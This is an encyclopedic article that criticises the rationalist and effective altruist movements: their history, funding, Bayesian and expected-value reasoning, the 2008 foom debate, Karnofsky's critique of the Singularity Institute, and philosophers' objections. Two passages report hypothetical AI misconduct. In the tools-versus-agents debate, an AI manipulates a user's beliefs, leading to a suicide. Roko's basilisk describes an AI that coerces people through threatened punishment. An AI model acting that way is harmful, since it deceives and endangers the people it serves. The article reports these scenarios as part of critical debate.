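# Criticism of the Rationalist and Effective Altruist Communities: Their Reasoning, Institutions and Influence

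## The rationalist and effective altruist communities, and what their critics claim

The rationalist community and effective altruism are two overlapping movements that took shape on blogs and in philosophy seminars in the 2000s. Rationalists, who have no connection with the rationalism of Descartes, try to reason better using probability and the study of cognitive bias. Effective altruists, or EAs, try to find and fund whatever does the most good per unit of money or time. Members of both were early to believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they now fund, staff and advise much of the work on that risk. Philosophers, sociologists, journalists, former members and, more recently, American officials have criticised how both movements think and organise themselves.

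### Origins

In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite habits such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, in 2009. According to the site's *A Brief History of LessWrong*, it started with a long series of his daily essays, the "Sequences", on probability, quantum physics, ethics and changing one's mind. According to the LessWrong wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, some early users came from SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list for transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits). An interest in superhuman AI was therefore present from the start.

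Popular contributors soon had their own blogs. The best known is Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex, now called Astral Codex Ten. *ACX Survey Results 2025* covers responses from 5,975 of its readers. Activity on LessWrong declined in 2015 and 2016, until a team led by Oliver Habryka rebuilt and relaunched the site in 2017.

Effective altruism began with charity. According to GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs in 2007 and raised $300,000 from former colleagues to start it. GiveWell looks for charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life.

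The two Oxford groups then wanted a parent charity so that they could hire staff, and seventeen people voted on its name. They chose the Centre for Effective Altruism in December 2011, as MacAskill recounts in the chapter *The Definition of Effective Altruism*. They had intended the name for a legal entity with no public presence. A contributor to the SL4 wiki had already written about "effective altruism" in 2003, and Yudkowsky used "effective altruist" in 2007, though he has declined credit for coining the term.

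Most of the large-scale funding came from one couple. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away their fortune in their lifetimes, according to Open Philanthropy's *About Us*. Good Ventures and GiveWell formed a partnership that grew into Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and had by then directed more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

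### The institutions by function

| Function | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Funders | Coefficient Giving; Good Ventures; GiveWell, which also evaluates charities |
| Research groups | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began as Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute; the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024; Rethink Priorities |
| Career advice | 80,000 Hours |
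| Forums and meetings | LessWrong; the EA Forum; Astral Codex Ten; the EA Global conferences |
| Fellowships | MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors; the Horizon Institute, which places technology fellows in US government offices |
| AI companies with historical ties | Anthropic; OpenAI; Google DeepMind |

The companies in the last row are commercial developers, tied to the movement mainly through people and early funding. Many EAs went to work for them because they thought AI could do great good and great harm, and that someone had to work on its safety from inside.

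### Who belongs

Neither movement has a membership roll. The Wikipedia article *Rationalist community* describes borders that members dispute, and labels such as "rationalist-adjacent" and "post-rationalist" for people who want some distance. The overlap between the movements is large but partial. Of some 540 LessWrong users who answered the question in 2023, 28% called themselves effective altruists, 35% said "sorta" and 37% said no. In 2014, LessWrong was the most common place for effective altruists to have first heard of their movement, at 39%. In 2024 its share was below 10%, well behind 80,000 Hours and personal contacts.

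It is hard to say who belongs to the movement. In *Rat Traps*, the journalist Sheon Han describes years of reading the Sequences and related blogs without ever taking part in LessWrong or wanting to attend a meetup. A critic could count such a reader as part of the rationalist world, and a defender could just as easily leave him out. This ambiguity lets critics blame the movement for the conduct of anyone who once borrowed its vocabulary, and lets members disown anyone who embarrasses them.

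*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, by Forlini and Beatrice Nolan (2026), cites the latest EA Survey, from 2024, in which 68.8% of respondents were men, 75% were white, the average age was 32.4, and 70% leaned left. Only 4.5% leaned right. Among those who named a university, about 30% had attended one of the world's top 25. The median age has risen from 25 in 2014 to 31, and the share of undergraduates has fallen by almost half since 2020. Nobody knows how well the 2,078 respondents represent the movement, and the survey team suspects that less committed people answer less often.

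Rationalists have a reputation as libertarians, which survey data only partly support. Han notes that in the 2024 survey of Astral Codex Ten readers, about 20% chose "libertarian", compared with 35% for "liberal" and 30% for "social democratic".

### The shared tools

Both communities treat belief as a matter of degree. Bayesian updating means using Bayes' rule to revise a probability given new evidence. Suppose a donor thinks that one in five school health programmes of a certain kind raises attendance, and a trial of one such programme then reports a gain. Trials like this report a gain 80% of the time when the programme works and 10% of the time when it does not. Out of 100 programmes, 20 work, and trials report a gain for 16 of them. The other 80 do not work, but trials report a gain for 8 of them. So 16 of the 24 reported gains come from programmes that work, and the donor should raise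 the probability that this programme works from 20% to about 67%.

Nobody disputes that arithmetic, but people do dispute the inputs. If useless programmes get good results 40% of the time, perhaps because researchers don't publish their failures, the same trial raises the donor's confidence only to 33%.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A grant that is certain to save 10 lives has an expected value of 10 lives. A grant with a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 100,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so it ranks higher even though it will almost certainly save nobody. Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may not have been born yet. They apply the same calculation to future generations, where the stakes are far larger and the probabilities much harder to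 estimate. EAs recognise this difficulty, and *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes one donor as saying that, from a longtermist view, expected values are "kind of like magic numbers".

To choose between whole fields, EAs rank causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness: how large a problem is, how far extra effort would reduce it, and how little others already do about it. One common version turns these into three ratios and multiplies them:

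- importance: good done per percent of the problem solved
- tractability: percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources
- neglectedness: percent increase in resources per extra dollar

The middle units cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar. But the result depends heavily on definitions. Global health campaigners had coined "neglected tropical diseases" for illnesses such as leprosy and dengue, in contrast with HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, which attracted more money. As Taillandier and colleagues describe, Max Dalton, later director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, grouped them all together in a 2015 analysis, arguing that the big three are also underfunded compared with other diseases. Malaria became "neglected" only because the comparison had changed. The new comparison may well be better for a donor, but it is a choice that the final ranking does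 not show.

A more modest device is the "epistemic status" label, a line at the top of a post where the writer states how sure they are and why, such as "fairly confident, after two days of reading". At best, it keeps readers from mistaking a guess for a finding. But it takes almost no effort to write, and readers can't tell from the label alone whether the stated confidence is justified.

### Three claims that critics run together

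Some critics object to the movements' values and would do so however well the members reasoned. Most other critics make at least one of three claims about the movements' reasoning and institutions, and often make more than one in the same article.

The most straightforward criticism is that the communities reason poorly. To establish this, a critic has to show that a particular inference fails, or compare the communities' predictions with those of people who reason differently. Pointing to a general air of overconfidence is not enough. Deworming offers a small example of the first kind of evidence. Taillandier and colleagues report that in 2012 Giving What We Can revised its 2009 estimate of the cost-effectiveness of deworming treatments, after significant errors came to light in the figures it had used. This can fairly be described as both false precision and honest correction. Knowing how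 often such errors occur, and how that rate compares with the rate at other grant-makers, would settle more.

One interviewee in the same study remarked that none of the main advocates for EA's causes had an academic or professional background in them: hedge-fund staff started GiveWell, philosophers started Giving What We Can, and Yudkowsky dropped out of high school. The lack of such a background is a reason to check their work more carefully, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong.

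The movement's turn from global poverty towards AI risk is harder to judge because the two causes rest on such different kinds of evidence. Earlier critics saw the turn as a retreat from evidence into speculation. Taillandier and colleagues see it as an ongoing dispute among EAs about what philanthropy is for, and decline to call it a basic flaw in EA thinking. Their reading fits the surveys better than the idea that EAs as a whole abandoned poverty for AI risk. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary of research by Julie Pedersen and David Moss, reports that around 70% of respondents in 2024 rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about as many gave global health and poverty the same rating.

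Another complaint is that the institutions are insular or unaccountable. This can be checked against records of who funds whom, who sits on which board, who can dismiss whom, and what happens to people who complain. Critics have in mind careers like that of Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, helped run Open Philanthropy until 2023, and joined Anthropic in 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. GiveWell (2017), however, states that it and its former partner have separate staff, money and governing bodies, and that support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures may cover at most 20% of GiveWell's operating expenses. A fair test would also compare these institutions with others, since many academic specialties and charitable foundations are small and bring the same people together repeatedly. Even if the complaint is correct, the network's conclusions could still be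 true.

The most ambitious claim is that the communities' conclusions come from style and social reward instead of evidence. Han makes a version of it, describing bloggers who cite mainly one another and a community that rewards both real weirdness and the appearance of it. This is the impression of a long-time reader, and Han doesn't support it with counts. Because the claim is causal, it is harder to establish than the other two. A critic has to show that members would believe something else if the rewards were different and the evidence the same.

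Survey data are relevant to this question but do not settle it. Ballan reports that engagement with EA is by far the strongest predictor of which causes a respondent favours, and highly engaged people give AI risk more weight than others do. They also have closer social ties to the movement, with 61% naming personal contact with EAs as important in getting them involved, compared with 27% of the less engaged. People may absorb the views of their new friends, or those who already worry about AI may get more involved because EA gives them a way to work on it. Those who stay longer will also have read more of the arguments. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same people over years, or put the same arguments to outsiders who stand to gain nothing by agreeing.

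### When the origin of a belief matters

Defenders often answer this last claim by calling it a genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating the origin of a belief as proof that the belief is false. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of later measurements. Likewise, AI may be dangerous even if a person came to fear it at nineteen, through LessWrong, among friends who admired the fear.

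This answer applies to arguments that the listener can check, but much of what the public hears about AI risk is testimony. A legislator who learns that some researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% cannot check the reasoning behind the number, and must decide how far to trust the researchers. The origins of a claim matter in such cases because, by Bayes' rule, a warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to give it if there were no danger.

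Agreement is also weaker evidence when people got their view from the same source. Suppose that a listener starts at 10%, and that any one adviser is twice as likely to warn of a real danger as of an imaginary one. Five advisers who reached their view separately double the odds five times, which takes the listener from 1:9 to 32:9, or about 78%. If all five took the view from the same essay and did no checking of their own, their agreement counts only once, and the listener should stop at 2:9, or about 18%, which is still higher than 10%. A critic who shows that a community's members learned their views from one another has therefore given a reason to give their agreement less weight, but no reason to think they are wrong.

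Members of real communities work out some of their shared views for themselves and repeat others they have read or heard, in proportions that vary from one community to another. In Ballan's summary, respondents who defer more to mainstream experts tend to give AI risk a lower priority. Those who give it a high priority may have examined the arguments and found the experts unconvincing, or they may defer just as much to different people.

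## First objections to the reasoning, 2006 to 2014

Most of the main objections to rationalist and effective altruist reasoning first came from people inside the communities or close to them. Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky's view of AI on Overcoming Bias, the blog Hanson had co-founded. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell criticised how some donors used expected value, and later criticised the institute where Yudkowsky worked. These critics knew their opponents' arguments well, so they could usually point to the step they rejected.

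### The 2008 debate on a sudden intelligence explosion

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias debating whether generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called going "foom". According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated the same themes live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011.

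Yudkowsky argued that human researchers improve computers while their own brains stay much the same, but an AI that could do AI research would improve its own ability to do that research. Each gain could then speed up the next, and he thought one project might pull far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson argued from past accelerations in economic growth. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. Despite the faster growth, no single farm or factory took over the world, because neighbours copied new methods or traded for their products. He expected AI to spread in the same way, through many small advances at many competing firms.

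The mechanism alone could not show whether an intelligence explosion would happen, because that depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, which nobody in 2008 had measured. Suppose an AI takes a month to make itself 10% faster at research. If each further 10% needs the same amount of work, the AI finishes each round sooner than the one before, and an endless series of rounds would fit inside eleven months. If each further 10% needs 20% more work than the last, every round takes longer than the one before, and there is no explosion.

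Hanson preferred theories that people had already tested on other data. Yudkowsky replied that farming and industry were poor guides to AI, since human brains had hardly changed during either. Past cases may leave out the one feature that matters, but a model built for a single unprecedented event is very hard to check. An economist writing on Econlib agreed with Hanson that AI would spread gradually, and also doubted superintelligence itself, arguing that observation teaches more about the world than imagination.

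Yudkowsky later wrote that AI in the 2010s had advanced earlier and faster than the view he defended against Hanson had predicted. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than his model. But it also meant that his prediction had failed, and faster progress across a whole industry does not show that one project will get far ahead of the rest.

### Why a rough estimate deserves a discount

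Karnofsky's dispute over expected value began with deworming. In 2010 William MacAskill, then named Will Crouch, recommended the charity Deworm the World, which spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes. According to published figures, deworming cost $3.40 per year of healthy life. MacAskill argued that even if the charity wasted the other 26%, the cost would rise only to $4.60, which was still excellent. He concluded that donors could recommend the charity without looking into the rest of its work.

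In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky objected to ranking charities by their estimated value while ignoring how reliable each estimate was. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate accounts for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's score at the site's average, which was then 3.66. Under the same rule, the restaurant with three reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 would score 4.70.

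For charities, Karnofsky used two bell curves. One describes what a donor expects of such projects before seeing any estimate, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. The other describes the error in the estimate, with a standard deviation of e. If the estimate is X, Bayes' rule gives an average of 0 and X in which each counts in proportion to one over its variance:

adjusted value = X · s² / (s² + e²)

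If s = 1 and X = 10, the adjusted value is 5 when e = 1 and 10/101, or about 0.1, when e = 10. Both estimates are 10 and neither is biased, but the adjusted value of the rougher one is about a fiftieth as large. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request.

Toby Ord of Giving What We Can agreed with the adjustment. He wrote that if someone scores 150 on one IQ test, we should expect a lower score on the next. He said that his group already made such adjustments informally, and that Karnofsky was conflating the goal of maximising expected value with the mistake of calculating it badly. Karnofsky replied that the group's recommendations closely followed the published cost figures, and that it had published no analysis of how wrong those figures might be.

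Later in 2011, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* supported Karnofsky on this practical point. It reported major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost estimates for aid. These problems had led GiveWell to conclude that such formal estimates face major hurdles in general.

Amodei took the objection further in the comments on the GiveWell post. He accepted expected value as a goal but thought explicit calculations were usually misleading in practice. He saw a "dangerously seductive quality" in the language, arguing that once people write down numbers, they start to take them literally, even when they know better.

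The adjustment has its own weakness, because someone has to choose the starting expectation. A commenter, David Barry, took a published figure of about $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. If most such charities differ in cost by a factor of up to 10,000, a typical one would need about $4,500 to save a life. If they differ by a factor of only 10, it would need about $260. Barry later noticed that he had not adjusted the $100 figure itself, but his example still shows how much the result depends on the assumed spread.

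Karnofsky thought people could rarely justify such a choice formally, and preferred to state an intuition openly and let others challenge it. He admitted that gut feeling can be an excuse for believing what one wants. Stating intuitions openly avoids false precision, but it gives outsiders less to check.

### Pascal's mugging

The problem is most extreme in a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people if you refuse. However small a probability you give the threat, the stranger can name a number of victims large enough to make paying look like the better bet.

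Karnofsky answered that more extreme claims rest on rougher estimates. If the error e is as large as the claimed value X, and s = 1, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). The table compares this with the apparently cautious assumption that the claim has a 99.99% chance of being worthless.

| Claimed value X | Value after a 99.99% discount | Value after Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | about 0.1 |
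| 1,000 | 0.1 | about 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | about 0.000001 |

A bigger threat always counts for more under a fixed discount, but it counts for less under Karnofsky's adjustment, which matches how most people would treat the mugger.

Ord objected that the bell curve was the wrong shape for such cases. It gives a result ten standard deviations above the mean a chance of roughly 1 in 10²³, so it nearly rules out enormous effects before anyone has argued for them. Someone who thinks that a few actions affect billions of people would start from a distribution that gives extreme results a higher probability, and the adjusted value might then not shrink as the claim grows. Karnofsky answered that most of his argument did not need a bell curve. The general case for discounting shaky estimates does hold without one, but his solution to the mugging depends heavily on it.

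Some donors argued that even a tiny chance of preventing human extinction outweighed every other cause. Yudkowsky rejected that argument and maintained that the chance of an AI catastrophe was not tiny. Pascal's mugging is therefore a fair objection to those donors' argument but not to Yudkowsky's. His critics have to dispute his estimate of the probability, as many later did.

### Chapman on "pop Bayesianism"

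In 2013 David Chapman, who writes the website Meaningness, criticised the way rationalists talked about Bayes' rule. He had watched a video by Julia Galef, a prominent advocate of Bayesian thinking. By his account, she admitted that people can rarely apply the formula, and essentially advised them to hold beliefs less firmly when contrary evidence appears. Chapman thought this advice was common sense. He compared the formula to a religious icon that people honour to show they belong.

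Chapman worried that the mathematics would make people overconfident, because they would think it justified whatever they already believed. Karnofsky's point about guessed inputs makes this worry more precise, because a guess can look like a result once someone puts it through a formula. Chapman's evidence was only an untested impression that Bayesians he met online were often sure of unlikely things.

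In *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*, Alexander (2013) replied that fewer people have this supposed common sense than it seems. As a medical student, he had discussed whether to commit a patient who had made vaguely suicidal remarks. A fellow student wanted to commit the man if there was any chance that he might shoot himself. Alexander pointed out that there is some chance anyone might, so doctors have to decide how much is too much. He argued that people manage without probability theory in everyday life but need it for unfamiliar questions, such as those in politics, religion and charity.

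Chapman answered that Bayesianism was "extremely limited" rather than wrong. He argued that the word meant almost nothing if it only required paying attention to evidence, and that hardly anyone practiced Bayesianism in the stricter sense of always applying Bayes' rule. He also complained that a single probability combines very different kinds of uncertainty, such as measurement error and mistakes in the model. One defender replied that an analyst can give each of these its own distribution. That works well for measurement error, which people can estimate by measuring again, but less well for a mistake in the model that nobody has thought of yet.

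### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky took AI risk seriously but did not think the Singularity Institute was a good place to give money. In GiveWell (2010) he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off.

The Singularity Institute expected that someone would eventually build an AI far more intelligent than people, which would reshape the world to suit the AI's own goals. The institute planned to work out in advance how to build a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals fit what humans want. *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), published on LessWrong that May, raises three objections to this plan and then discusses the organisation itself.

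Karnofsky first argued that the institute could cause a disaster even if it built an AI it believed to be Friendly. He put the chance above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, largely agreed that the task was that hard, but replied that the objection mattered only if somebody had a safer alternative.

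In an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky had worked out a distinction between "tools" and "agents" (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). A tool such as Google Maps finds the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to drive. An agent would find the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky argued that a very intelligent tool would have no goal of its own and so no reason to deceive anyone, and that the institute had simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent.

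Yudkowsky replied that "just show me the plan" is easy to say but hard to program. A powerful system might propose a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, and people might be unable to check by hand what the sequence would do. If programmers told the system to choose explanations that leave users with accurate beliefs, it might pick one that makes its own prediction come true. In one example from the discussion, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, is told that death is certain, and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. Muehlhauser added that agents would be so useful that someone would build one even if the first six teams held back.

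Later developments in AI fit Muehlhauser's view better on this point. The first popular chatbots were close to Karnofsky's tools, since they mostly answered questions and left people to act. Karnofsky was right that very capable software could exist in tool form, but companies then turned the same kind of model into agents that carry out long tasks themselves.

Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the plan depended on too many specific guesses about the future. Other software might transform the world first, or AI might take a form that made the idea of Friendliness irrelevant. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the idea would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. Muehlhauser answered that the institute wanted to train experts who could judge the safety of many possible designs. Karnofsky accepted that this weakened his objection, but pointed out that a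 broader mission also made the institute harder to hold to account, so donors would need more evidence that its staff were exceptional.

Karnofsky had not found that evidence. The institute had few endorsements from experts and had set itself few tests it could fail. Its supporters seemed to think they were more rational than other people, and pointed to Yudkowsky's essays as proof. He enjoyed the essays, but compared them to good writing about basketball, which doesn't prove that the writer can play. In 2009 the institute had also lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

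Muehlhauser conceded most of this. He agreed that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and he listed improvements such as having several people check the accounts. He recalled that when he took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Karnofsky's criticisms of the organisation were his best supported, since its own director largely accepted them.

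### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky (2016) reported in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had become more positive about work on AI risk and about the effective altruism community. He gave his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 Karnofsky had assumed that a question this important must have experts somewhere, and that their silence meant they had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got the impression that many AI researchers had never thought about the subject, or avoided it for fear of looking unserious. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the institute. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that the problem was real,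 and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the researchers he came across used his argument about tools and agents.

He also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for results. He thought this might make agents easier to build than tools, and might make the agents' reasoning harder to inspect. The institute, by then called MIRI, had also become better run.

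Karnofsky deserves credit for making a prediction and admitting that it had failed. Much of his new evidence, though, was about how people reacted to the argument. The lack of a good rebuttal showed that he had been wrong to assume one existed, but it was much weaker evidence that the danger was real. He acknowledged that the case was far from settled and that a reader who still held his old views might be reasonable.

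The lessons he drew had large consequences because he was by then helping to decide where Open Philanthropy gave its money. He would treat a lack of expert endorsement as weaker evidence against an idea, and give more weight to arguments that interested the relevant effective altruists. Open Philanthropy also began to fund the movement's growth. A funder that takes its lead from a community and also pays for its growth risks circularity, because the community's interest becomes a less independent guide.

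Karnofsky considered whether his social life had influenced him. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who was in charge of grants to the movement and had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Karnofsky judged that his changing social circle had played a part, though "a relatively minor one". Outsiders have no good way to check this, and he could not be certain himself.

He stood by his criticism of multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes, but conversations with MIRI staff, including Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), had convinced him that they rarely argued that way and were usually prepared to defend probabilities of at least 1% or 10%. He also still thought much of the movement cared too little about testing its ideas against results.

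### Roko's basilisk

The best-known story about LessWrong's reasoning concerns an argument that a user named Roko posted in July 2010. Roko imagined a future AI that wants to do as much good as possible, and so wishes people had built it sooner. It cannot change the past, but if people today can foresee that it will punish anyone who knew about it and failed to help, fear might make them help now. The argument relied on theories popular on the site about how agents should act when they can predict one another's choices. An obvious reply is that the AI gains nothing by punishing people once it exists, and has no reason to threaten anyone who ignores such threats.

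Yudkowsky attacked Roko's post angrily, deleted it and banned the subject for about five years. He later said that he had not thought the argument sound, but objected to spreading an idea that its own author believed could harm readers. Roko had mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute had nightmares about it.

In 2014 David Auerbach wrote about the "basilisk" in Slate, under a headline that called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Later retellings often treated it as something rationalists in general believed. The original episode shows only that an abstract argument badly frightened at least one person and that a moderator handled it poorly. Defenders of the site add that Roko meant the argument as a reason never to build the kind of AI it described. The ban on discussing it made the site harder to defend, because LessWrong's users couldn't publish rebuttals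 there while the story spread elsewhere.

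## Philosophers on charity, longtermism and democratic control, 2015 to 2023

Hanson, Karnofsky and Chapman had mostly asked whether rationalists' and effective altruists' calculations were correct. From 2015, academic philosophers asked what those calculations left out, and other critics then asked why such a small group should make them on everyone's behalf. By that time, effective altruism had a popular manifesto, MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, and enough money to influence what other charities did.

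### Measurement and political change

In the book MacAskill compares good deeds by counting quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, each equal to one year of life in full health. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan works through an example in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of the book. Drugs for a 40-year-old with AIDS raise her quality of life from 50% to 90% for five years and give her five more years at 90%, a gain of 6.5 QALYs. Curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 raises his from 40% to 100% for 50 years, a gain of 30 QALYs, so the cure does more good. The percentages come from asking people, and they vary with who is asked. Dialysis patients rate their own quality of life at 56%, while people who don't need dialysis guess 39%.

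Srinivasan thought the method had little to offer outside controlled interventions of this kind. MacAskill had used it to advise an Oxford student who was thinking of going into politics. Historically, one in thirty ambitious students on her course had become an MP. He combined those odds with an estimate of the resources an MP controls and valued her attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan asked what the figure would be for an anti-capitalist revolutionary, who hopes for a world so different that nobody can put a value or a probability on it. She called the movement "profoundly individualistic". Its members took the world as given and asked what one more donor should do, which left out the trade rules, debts and wars that keep people poor.

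She also conceded that effective altruists, being committed to whatever does the most good, could in principle support a revolution, and that some were already working on factory farming and immigration reform. Halfway through the book she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity MacAskill recommends. The EA Forum member who opened a *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* called her piece some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time.

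Iason Gabriel's *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017) made the complaint about measurement more exact. Randomised trials suit treatments that researchers can give to some villages and withhold from others, which they cannot do with a national campaign or a change in trade law. All but one of the top charities that GiveWell and Giving What We Can then recommended worked on neglected tropical diseases, where trials are plentiful. Yet by estimates Gabriel cites, trade protectionism costs the poorest countries about $100 billion a year, and illicit financial flows cost them another $25 billion. A campaign against either might do the most good per dollar even with a small chance of success. This objection appeals to expected value, a standard the movement itself uses.

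The result of an evaluation can depend on when it is done as well as how. Gabriel imagined a donor choosing between contractors who would build a village a good water system and a project in which the villagers would build a slightly worse one themselves. An evaluator who measured the results on the day of completion would prefer the contractors, but one who measured them ten years later might not, because the villagers may look after what they built and use the skills again. Gabriel also doubted that a movement which changes its priorities with the evidence could achieve what the abolitionists did, because the abolitionists kept going when the odds looked bad.

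Gabriel also raised a less familiar problem for small donors. If a student stops giving to a top charity, a large foundation such as Good Ventures will probably fill the gap. The student's gift therefore mostly frees money for the foundation to spend elsewhere, which is not the effect advertised to the student. Gabriel still thought the movement deserved support, and he suggested changes, such as checking whether a recommended policy seriously harms anyone.

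### The replies

Jeff McMahan, in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016), accepted Srinivasan's description but denied that it was a fault. "I am neither a community nor a state," he wrote, arguing that a person can only decide what to do given what others are likely to do. He thought some people should work on institutions and others should help directly. Condemning the second group, he argued, is like condemning a doctor for treating the wounded instead of ending the war.

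McMahan found the philosophers' criticisms weak and often sneering, but he thought some economists had a serious case. Foreign charities can draw effort away from a state's own services. They can also help a dictator stay in power, because providing what his government should provide reduces discontent and leaves him more money for soldiers. These claims are empirical, so evidence can settle them, and they cast doubt on the effective altruists' results under any moral theory.

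In *Effective altruism*, Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017) replied that Gabriel had described something much narrower than the real movement, roughly utilitarianism applied to health charities with trial evidence. Brian Berkey (2017) went further in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, arguing that no version of the complaint about institutions is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments. Alexander Dietz then suggested that the complaint was about obligations people hold collectively rather than individually. Berkey (2019) rejected that reading in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*.

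Richard Yetter Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, framed the reply as a dilemma. If the total evidence favours working for systemic change, effective altruists should do so by their own principles. If it doesn't, the critic has no reason to prefer systemic change either. The evidence includes history as well as trials, so someone who thinks civil rights activism has an excellent record can use that record to argue for similar activism now.

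This works as a defence of the principle, though Srinivasan had already granted most of it, but it does less to defend the practice. What the total evidence favours depends partly on what people have looked for, and a movement that spends its research budget on questions trials can answer will find most of its good evidence on those questions. Chappell is right that if measurability bias does harm, doing the most good requires correcting it, but somebody has to notice the bias first. Gabriel's complaint was largely about how effective altruists actually behave, which Chappell sets aside as having limited philosophical interest.

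The movement's behaviour gives mixed evidence of a bias towards what can be measured. By 2017 GiveWell had reduced its reliance on cost-per-healthy-year figures, and Open Philanthropy had concluded from natural experiments that campaigning for American prison reform was cost-effective. A preference for trials also can't explain the interest in existential risk, since nobody can run a trial of human extinction. Berkey argues in the movement's defence that people who will back a small chance of preventing extinction should be equally open to a small chance of reforming world trade. A critic could reply that AI risk is no easier to measure than trade reform, yet Chappell's list of four main causes includes global catastrophic risk and not trade reform. Measurability bias can't explain that difference, so either the case for AI risk is better or the people choosing found it more appealing.

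### Crary and the point of view of the universe

Alice Crary thought critics had conceded too much by arguing about which consequences to count. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, Crary (2021) criticizes the idea that moral thinking should proceed from what the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". Someone who reasons this way sets aside personal attachments, treats a distant child's suffering as equal to a nearby one's, and ranks outcomes by how much good each contains.

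She argues, roughly, that some things that matter morally are real features of the world, but only someone with the right sensitivity and involvement can recognise them. She draws on the view of a group of women who taught philosophy at Oxford around the Second World War, including Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, and on later work on racism and sexism. In her view, someone who reasons from a detached standpoint cannot recognise these things and so cannot give them their proper weight, even by adding justice to the factors in a calculation.

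Crary concludes that the phrase "most good" is confused. Suppose a man repays a debt to a rich lender instead of giving the money to a starving stranger. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may say that he kept his word but produced a worse outcome. On Crary's view, if repaying was right, the outcome was not worse in any sense, because welfare is one aim within morality and not a standard outside it.

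Crary's evidence comes from animal advocacy. Animal Charity Evaluators gave its top two ratings to nine groups in 2019. Eight dealt with farmed animals, and six of those mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator explained that it was more confident in its assessments of short-term welfare work than in those of long-term change. Crary (2020) writes in *Letter to a Young Philosopher* that activists at a summit in Miami that February complained that effective altruism's influence had cost them funding or pushed them to change their programmes to keep it. She says activists often mute such complaints for fear of offending funders.

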